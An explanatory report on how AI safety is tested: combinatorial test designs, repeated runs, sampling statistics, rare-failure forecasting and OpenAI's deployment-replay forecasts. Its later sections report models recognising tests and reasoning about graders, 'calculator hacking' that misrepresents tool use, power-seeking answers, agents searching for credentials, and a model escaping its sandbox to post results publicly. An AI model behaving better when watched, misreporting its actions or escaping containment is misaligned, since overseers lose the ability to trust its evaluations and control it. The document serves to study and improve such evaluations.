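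Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly in the original form and in all 40 versions with a single kind of damage, but it failed 28.7% of these in at least one joint condition. For Qwen3-VL the figures were 658 questions and 25.8%. Fewer than 0.6% of the joint answers were wrong, so the average barely reflected how many questions were vulnerable. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred and when only the question contained misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both were present.

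Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose 25 joint tests for each question:

| Choice of tests | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Heaviest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from three other models | 80% | 80% |

The four factors in the covering arrays were the kind and level of image damage and the kind and level of text damage. The arrays did better than random choice but worse than starting with the heaviest damage. Many failures occurred only with particular values of all four factors, and a strength-four array here would have to include all 400 conditions. The covering-array figures are averages over 64 designs with the same coverage guarantee. For Qwen2.5-VL, these designs found between 41% and 61% of the vulnerable questions.

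The number of factors needed to cause these failures depends on how the conditions are divided into factors. If each damaged photograph is a value of one 20-valued factor and each damaged question is a value of another, no failure can need more than two factors, but a pairwise array then needs all 400 tests. Finding that failures need few factors therefore means little unless we also know how many values each factor has.

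Wan and Wang also tested whether testing the heaviest damage can replace testing lighter damage. Among the questions each model had passed in every single-damage test and all 25 joint tests at the highest levels, Qwen2.5-VL failed 14.1% in some other joint condition and Qwen3-VL failed 11.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL, reducing the text damage by one level exposed more than half of the failed questions that the highest-level tests had missed. One reason is that each level was a separate edit, so a lighter version could misspell different words.

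The learned order found the most failures, but producing the records it relies on takes between 327,000 and 420,000 model calls, so it suits a developer that already has such records for earlier models. The four models have at most eight billion parameters, and their failures were wrong answers about photographs, so the percentages are weak evidence about refunds. They do show that low-strength arrays can miss a large share of a neural network's failures, even with only four factors.

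### Predicting triples from pairs

Average accuracy may follow simpler rules than individual failures do. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried to predict the effect of three or four simultaneous changes from tests of single changes and pairs of changes. They used five trained systems, which recognised digits, objects, road scenes and traffic signs, or judged whether two questions meant the same thing.

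Three kinds of change, each either absent or at one of five levels, give 216 settings. One setting has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. If the changes act independently and leave accuracy at 90%, 80% and 70% when applied alone, all three together should leave it at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%. Because real changes may interact, Arif and colleagues instead trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the results from the 91 settings with at most two changes, and used it to predict the results for the other 125.

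Across all 216 settings, more than 90% of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the measured accuracy, but 91 of those settings were used for training. The predictor had seen no settings where all three changes were at level three or higher, and its largest error in average accuracy there was 10.9 points. Across the experiments with three and four changes, the method used 60% to 80% fewer model runs than full testing. Arif and colleagues had tuned the predictor on some real three-way results, so a team without such results might get larger errors.

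These results give some support to the few-factors assumption, since single changes and pairs contained most of the information about average accuracy. They are less useful for a safety claim, because a prediction that may be wrong by several points cannot show that fewer than one refund in 10,000 goes wrong. In Wan and Wang's experiment, the average was also good even though many questions were vulnerable. The retailer could still use such predictions to decide which triples to test first.

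### Failures that appear only on some runs

The altitude fault appears every time its two values occur together, so one test is enough to find it. But an agent with a dangerous combination may fail on only some of its runs. If each run has a 1% chance of failing, the tester needs 299 runs of the same test for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

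Repeating each of the retailer's 75 pairwise tests 299 times would require 22,425 runs. A strength-four array with 1,875 tests would require 560,625 runs, more than running all 390,625 configurations once. Combinations that appear in several tests need fewer repeats of each test, but the array guarantees only that each combination appears at least once.

Repeating tests can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost only $227, or about three cents each, so the price depends heavily on the model and the task. Stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of trials by 78%. Bhardwaj also adds an "inconclusive" verdict to the usual pass and fail, for cases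 with too few runs to decide.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an early study of answer order, shows how chance can distort such results. The researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the researchers needed only six because they used a sequence covering array, a set of orders in which any three options appear in every possible sequence.

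A question counted as a failure if the model chose a different option in any of the six orders than in the original. The failure rate was 21% in marketing, where the model had answered 88% of the original questions correctly, and 98% in algebra, where it had answered 21% correctly. For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested all 23 orders other than the original. Testing six orders revealed between 78% and 100% as many failing questions as testing all 23, which seems good for about a quarter of the tests.

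However, the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question even when the order was the same. If it departed from its original answer in 5% of runs regardless of order, six further runs would produce at least one mismatch on 26% of questions (1 − 0.95⁶), which is higher than the failure rate in marketing. The researchers recommend repeating each order in future work, because without repeats they can't tell how many failures the order caused.

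Wan and Wang reran part of their experiment, choosing the most probable token every time. About 90% of the failures occurred again. Among an equal number of matched passes, 0.27% became failures for Qwen2.5-VL (only three of 1,111 answers) and 0.64% for Qwen3-VL. If the Qwen2.5-VL rate held for all of that model's roughly 215,000 passing joint answers, a second run would reveal about 580 new failures, half as many as the first run found.

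### Tests that run a fault without noticing it

When a failure occurs during a test, the oracle still has to detect it. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the tester needs 598 runs instead of 299. False alarms are less dangerous than missed failures, but they waste effort. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 recorded failures by hand and confirmed 57 as valid joint failures.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that testing could miss faults in agents' harnesses. It examined the automated tests of ten popular open-source agents, focusing on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the lines that read a requested tool call and decide whether it may run. On average, the tests ran only 44% of those lines and followed 41% of the branches, the paths that code can take at each decision.

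Xiong and colleagues also planted small faults in this code, and on average 33.6% of them made a test fail. About 38% were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that did run during a test, but every test still passed, so those misses were due to the oracle.

Xiong and colleagues took a random sample of 700 decisions in the code and checked whether the tests covered every outcome. The tests covered every outcome for 26% of the decisions and only some outcomes for 25%, and they never reached the other 50%. Coverage varied by the type of decision. The tests fully covered 38% of decisions about tool calls, but only nine of the 51 about recovering from errors. Even among the 30 decisions that enforced a policy, such as blocking a forbidden action, half had at least one untested outcome.

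These figures cover only the projects' automated tests, and developers may also have tried the agents by hand or on benchmarks. But a decision that no test reaches lacks even one-way coverage, so a pairwise array would be an ambitious goal for many harnesses.

Combinatorial testing is nevertheless better suited to the harness than to the model. A harness is ordinary code with nested conditions, like the software in NIST's records. Its developers can also replace the model with a script that always gives the same reply, so each test takes little compute and doesn't need 299 runs. Kimi Code, the best-tested of the ten agents, has reusable scripted models, and its tests caught 71% of the planted faults. The scripted replies have to match the formats the harness accepts, or the test stops before it reaches the code of interest.

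Xiong and colleagues designed a test generator around those formats, and it found 122 faults in the agents' current versions. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. It also detected 43 of 250 known faults from the agents' past, while the best general-purpose generator detected two. Their generator still missed more than 80% of the known faults, so a pass from such a tool does not prove that the harness is sound.

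## Estimating untested configurations from a sample

A covering array helps testers find failures but gives little idea of how common they are, because it includes a combination whether a thousand integrators use it or none do. If two of the retailer's 75 pairwise tests fail, it doesn't follow that 2.7% of real products would. A random sample can easily miss a rare combination, but its failure rate estimates the rate in the whole population, including the members that nobody tested.

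### What to draw, and from which list

Random sampling needs a sampling frame, a list of the population from which every member has a known chance of selection. For the retailer's eight factors, a program can simply pick one of the five values for each factor at random, discard impossible combinations and repeat. But this gives every possible combination the same chance, so the result describes possible configurations rather than the ones in use. To estimate the failure rate across its market, a developer would have to sample real integrations in proportion to their use, then sample inputs at random within each one, perhaps from recorded conversations.

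Nobody has a complete list of integrations. A developer can list the customers who buy access to its model directly, but it may not see those who buy access through a cloud company, and it has no record of what people do with weights they have downloaded. One customer may also run several agents and rewrite their prompts every week, so a list of customers is not a list of configurations. Some of the integrations that a safety claim is meant to cover don't exist yet.

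A sample supports no conclusion about integrations missing from the list it was drawn from. If the list covers 80% of integrations and the sample shows that at most 1% of the listed ones are unsafe, the unsafe share of all integrations could still be as high as 20.8% (0.8 × 1% + 20%). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another unless a further assumption links them. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

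### Three hundred clean configurations

Suppose that a developer does have a complete list of 100,000 configurations, tests 300 at random and finds none unsafe. By the rule of three, with configurations in place of uses, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe share is 3/300, or 1%, so up to 1,000 of the 100,000 may be unsafe. The developer would have to test about 3,000 configurations, and find none unsafe, to lower that count to 100. The length of the list hardly affects the percentage, but a longer list raises the count. With the same result from 300 of the retailer's 390,625 configurations, up to 3,906 may be unsafe.

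This calculation assumes that testing always detects an unsafe configuration. If "unsafe" means failing in 1% of uses, an unsafe configuration has a 37% chance of showing no failure in 100 runs. Allowing for those misses raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. With 300 runs per configuration, the chance of a miss falls to 5%, but the whole test takes 90,000 runs.

Testers also have to be careful about what they count as one trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each depending on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or random seed.

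### Why more runs cannot replace more configurations

Setting up a new configuration usually costs more than repeating an old one, so testers are tempted to run a few configurations many times. But runs of the same configuration tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional run adds less information than the one before. The statistician's measure of this is the intra-class correlation, *ρ*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

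*ρ* = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The correlation between test outcomes within a configuration is 0 if every configuration has the same failure rate, and 1 if each configuration either always fails or never does. With an average failure rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the configurations' failure rates have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points.

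If a tester runs each configuration *m* times, for *n* runs in total, the design effect and the effective sample size are

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*n*ₑ = *n*/*D*

With 50 configurations, 200 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, *D* is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. The 10,000 runs then carry about as much information on the average failure rate as 478 independent ones. Spreading the same number of runs over more configurations helps a great deal:

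| Configurations | Runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 20.9 | 478 |
| 500 | 20 | 2.9 | 3,448 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1.4 | 7,143 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

With 50 configurations, no number of runs can raise the effective sample size above 50/0.1, or 500.

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied a related correction to language models. Measured correlations can be well above 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individuals in their answers, the correlation between replies to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 replies per prompt, the study's 2,400 replies were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that configurations explained 39.4% of the variation in agents' scores when failed runs were counted. At that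 correlation, the 10,000 runs would be equivalent to about 126 independent runs.

The same study shows that a single run is not enough to judge one configuration, because in 42% of cases an agent finished in some runs of a configuration but not in others. Running each sampled configuration once is the most efficient way to estimate the average over a market, but an integrator who wants to evaluate its own product needs to run it many times.

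When a sample contains no failures, a cautious tester can apply the rule of three to the number of configurations tested. If 50 configurations show no failures, up to about 6% of all configurations could still fail every time, so without further assumptions the overall failure rate could also be 6%. Using the effective sample size instead gives 3/478, or 0.6%, but Kaur warns against this because the design effect is an approximation about variance and does not turn correlated runs into a smaller number of independent ones.

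### Splitting the variation by source

Configurations differ in several factors, and a tester with a limited budget needs to know which ones to vary. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates how much each factor contributes to the variation in scores. For example, an essay's mark depends on the student, the question, the marker and the marker's mood. If markers disagree widely about the same essays, hiring a second marker will help more than having the first mark everything twice.

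Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example in which three models grade 120 pieces of writing, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. The data are simulated, so they illustrate only the arithmetic. Real differences between the pieces have a variance of 1.089. Four sources of error can change how the pieces compare:

- The models disagree about which pieces are better (0.154).
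- The versions of the instructions favour different pieces (0.052).
- Particular pairings of model and instructions favour different pieces (0.072).
- Repeated runs differ (0.108).

The generalizability coefficient is the real variance divided by the sum of the real variance and the error. For one model, one prompt and one run, it is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. Averaging over several models, prompts or runs divides the error from that source by the number averaged. Five runs with the same model and prompt therefore reduce only the error from runs, and the coefficient rises to 0.78. Using two models with two prompts each takes only four runs and raises it to 0.88.

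Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to real results from 22 agent benchmarks. For nine of them, they estimated how reliably a benchmark ranks models when the harness might change. Leaving out a small residual term, the error in such a ranking is

*V*(model × task)/number of tasks + *V*(model × harness)/number of harnesses

where *V*(model × harness) is the variance that arises because some harnesses suit some models better. Adding tasks shrinks only the first term. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153, and on no benchmark would it gain more than about 0.10. The same benchmarks ranked fixed pairs of model and harness very reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to the products on it and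 a poor guide to the same models in other products.

These estimates are rough because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. They also concern task success, and the harnesses were those already on the leaderboard, not a random sample. Gringras's estimate of 0.251 for safety scores came from the same theory and was just as uncertain.

A high coefficient also doesn't mean a system is safe. Kishore gave all the simulated graders a bias towards long answers, and the coefficient counted the bias as real variation because every grader shared it. Similarly, a model that leaked customers' data equally often in every harness would create no variation between harnesses.

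### Predicting the combinations nobody tested

The results from tested configurations can also train a statistical model that predicts the rest. An early example is PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, designed to show how a model's score varies over many wordings of a prompt. It gives each wording *i* a quality *θᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty *βⱼ*, and predicts that the model answers correctly with probability

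*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *βⱼ*))

A wording with quality 1 should succeed 73% of the time on a question with difficulty 0, and 27% of the time on one with difficulty 2. The tester runs a small, balanced selection of wording-question pairs, fits the qualities and difficulties to the results, and uses the formula to estimate success rates for the other pairs.

PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of scores across 100 wordings of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using only as many answers as it takes to test two wordings in full. A good estimate of the median score often needed only 200 answers, about 1% of the total or less. Scores for the best and worst wordings were harder to estimate, and a safety claim depends most on the worst ones. PromptEval also requires a list of wordings to start from, so evaluators still need a sampling frame.

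*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to agents by replacing the quality of a wording with the sum of a model's ability and a harness's ability. This makes it possible to predict how an untested pair will perform, provided that the model and the harness have each appeared in other tested pairs. On two coding benchmarks, the predictions beat a baseline that used each task's average success rate.

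Adding the two abilities assumes that a good harness helps every model, which can be badly wrong for attack results. In the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, the CACTUS harness protected GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.5. An additive model fitted to GPT-5.2's two results and to GPT-5.5's result without a harness would predict that the adaptive attack succeeds on about 0.9% of requests against GPT-5.5 in CACTUS, but it succeeded on 60%.

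*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) adds a separate effect for each pair and formally tests whether simple addition is enough. This is an improvement, but the tester can measure a pair's own effect only by running that pair. For an untested pair, the tester can only widen the margin of error by the amount that tested pairs typically depart from addition.

Other methods predict from similarity. *ProEval* (2026) tests about 1% of a benchmark and predicts the remaining results from earlier data. On new benchmarks, where it had to rely on the similarity between prompts, it beat random sampling on six of nine. An integrator who uses such predictions to choose a prompt should test the chosen prompt on fresh data, because the best score in a set is partly luck and exaggerates how good that prompt is (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

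### Choosing the next robot trial

Trials on physical robots are slow. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a predictive model could reduce the number needed. They trained an existing robot model further on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright and putting a block in a pot. They then varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table's height and a camera's position. To get true scores to compare with the predictions, they ran every setup that the arm could reach, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each.

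The method starts with 30 random trials, fits a model that predicts the score of every other setup and the uncertainty of each prediction, and tries the setup that should be most informative. It then refits the model and repeats. With a budget of 100 trials, it typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Random testing was still a strong baseline, and not every version of the method beat it.

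The predictive model also estimated average scores well for a camera position and a table height that the robot had not been trained on. Changing both lowered the score by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so adding separate effects gave a much better estimate here than it did for GPT-5.5 in CACTUS.

The retailer would find this harder to copy. Two positions a few centimetres apart usually give similar results, so a trial at one helps predict the result at the other, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a refund tool and a web browser. The scores also measured progress on the task rather than harm, and a hundred trials covered about an eighth of the setups for each task. In addition, the rule of three doesn't apply to trials chosen for their information. If all 100 trials were free of harm, only the 30 chosen at random would support a simple upper bound, which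 would be 10%.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

None of these methods can estimate a failure too rare to appear in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that a prompt can be close to causing a failure without causing one. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

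*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

In the cases the researchers studied, the highest scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts grew tenfold. They therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a sample and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose that a developer tests 1,000 system prompts. One in 100 gives a probability of at least 0.1% of an unauthorised refund, and one in 1,000 gives at least 1%. Between these two points, −ln *p* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so each tenfold step divides it by 1.5. Extending the line gives:

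| Rarity of the system prompt | −ln *p* | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

In a similar test on configurations, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how often each prompt led the same model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of such an answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the sample made the bad answer more likely than not.

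Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the bad answer more likely than not were typically off by a factor of about 11. The main alternative, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was off by a factor of more than 10,000. In a separate test with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the line fitted to the highest scores underestimated the worst case 34% of the time. The questions about power-seeking were artificial, and answers to them may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

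Measuring small probabilities by repetition is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling instead. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect harmful replies from it, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. The method needs access to the model's internals, which most integrators lack.

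### When the extrapolation breaks

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the sample and that the sample includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050.

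The same can happen with configurations. Suppose the dangerous integrations are the one in 5,000 that combine a web browser with no approval rule. A market of 100,000 integrations would contain about 20 of them, but a random sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the line would describe only the safer integrations. More data from the safer integrations would not help, but if the developer suspects the combination, it can sample those integrations separately and weight the result by their share of use.

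Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could do this before release, but an integrator usually could not.

Very rare failures are hard to measure directly, which is why people want forecasts of them and also why those forecasts are hard to check. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, because they needed the true answer for comparison. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a different method to estimate rare failures, relative to a stated distribution of prompts. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where both were possible, but the researchers do not claim that the method is accurate for rarer failures. A developer that tests 1,000 configurations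 and forecasts the worst in ten million is therefore extending a straight line well beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

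## Replaying past traffic before release

A developer has no list of every integration, but it has logs of conversations from its own products, which contain real requests in their actual proportions. Before releasing a new model, the developer can give it those conversations and count how often its replies go wrong. OpenAI published a method for doing this, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for the method, from tests on OpenAI's own releases.

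### How a replay works

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Delete the current model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model (the one awaiting release) write a new reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
4. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
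5. Fix a grading model's instructions for each kind of failure and record the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
6. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Fixing the instructions in advance stops the developer from redefining a failure once the results are in.

Suppose a customer of the shoe retailer wrote that a heel had come off after two days, and the old model asked for a photograph. The replay deletes that question and has the new model reply instead. The new model might also ask for a photograph, or it might give or refuse a refund. The replay ends with that reply, because the customer's next message answered a question that the new model may not have asked. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

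### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues used each of the first three models' conversations to forecast its successor's failures. Of the 20 kinds of failure they tracked, 11 were harmful or forbidden content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

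The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a forecast on 6 March 2026, before release, but then made the replay more realistic and registered a new forecast on 20 April, after release. They first looked at the real failure rates on 21 April, so they made the revised forecast without knowing the outcome. It still came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

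Replay was compared with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of challenging prompts from past conversations in which a model had misbehaved. This test covers nine of the 20 categories. Over the three releases, the real failure rate in those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the test's six wrong predictions were for extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the challenging prompts, so the test predicted no change. Only four of the 13 changes were part of the blind forecast for GPT-5.4, though replay predicted all four correctly. With smaller changes included, replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 16.

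Forecasts of the actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a failure really occurs in ten of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
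|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

A much cheaper forecast is that nothing will change, so GPT-5.4 will fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat this forecast, but overall it did not. If *K* of *N* replies contain a failure, a forecast *p* receives the score

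−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*

where lower is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Three categories largely decided the result. In units of one ten-thousandth, replay lost 10.0 on fabricated facts and 5.7 on calculator hacking, and gained 9.7 on tool results. The other 17 categories nearly cancelled out, which left replay 6.5 behind in total.

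Replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But a developer cannot know before release which categories will change that much. Grouping the categories this way also favors replay in the first group, because the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of those 11. A developer might do best to assume the old rate unless replay shows a large change, although the study did not test that rule.

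The evidence that replay estimates rates better than the challenging prompts do is also weaker than the 92% figure suggests. For the forecast registered before release, the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.13). The difference was clear in the revised forecast (*p* = 0.006), but correcting an error in the estimates from the challenging prompts weakened the evidence for it (*p* = 0.047).

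### The 21-fold error

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Let *R* be its real failure rate, *S* its rate when replaying its own conversations, and *F* the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations. Then

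*R*/*F* = (*R*/*S*) × (*S*/*F*)

The model and the conversations are the same in *R* and *S*, so *R*/*S* measures how far the test environment differs from the real product. The environment is the same in *S* and *F*, so *S*/*F* measures the effect of a changed mix of conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21/2.5) in calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the replay software generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

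Here, the faulty copy of the product caused more error than changes in how people used the new model, which are the usual worry with old traffic. An integrator's replay could have the same problem, for example if its test server used a different chat template from its live server.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) partly avoids the problem by comparing two replays. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same past conversations in the same environment, so a fault that affects both equally cancels out. The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

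Comparing two replays does not correct for a fault that hides a failure completely, because neither replay shows the failure. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, given the earlier miss. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had changed the replay software in the meantime. Without that check, nobody can tell whether the forecasts have improved.

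Replay can also reveal failures that nobody expected. An audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is one example, and the failure was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI does not expect its current replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

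### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured such recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

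| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in real use came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors and other surprises also lead models to mention tests, in both real and replayed conversations.

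The results are less reassuring for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in replays of coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but these came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. The card also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in real use and replay.

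Even so, replay seems to give Astra fewer clues than purpose-built tests do. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. These measurements count only written mentions, and the news site Transformer points out that Astra writes down less than earlier models, so the true rates may be higher.

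### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent's reply may involve hundreds of tool calls, which makes it much harder to replay than a chat message. Restoring every file, website and database to its earlier state is often impossible, and giving an unreleased model the live tools could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model invent the tools' responses. This tool simulator has four aids:

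- the original conversation, so that it can return the same result when the new model makes the same call
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated copy where it can run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The judge was itself a version of GPT-5.4, so a better judge might still have detected differences. In the later system cards, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra.

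For Astra's system card, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol replay the same 54,218 tasks. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%), a gap too large to be chance. The result was similar without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, so its lower total does not mean it was safer in every respect.

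Some evidence suggests that such comparisons hold up in real use. Replay had suggested that serious misbehavior would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

The simulator has the least data to work from when a new model does something that older models never did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, so that it could post results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point, so their logs would contain no examples of what happens after a model gets out.

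### A public version with WildChat

Outside researchers cannot read a developer's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

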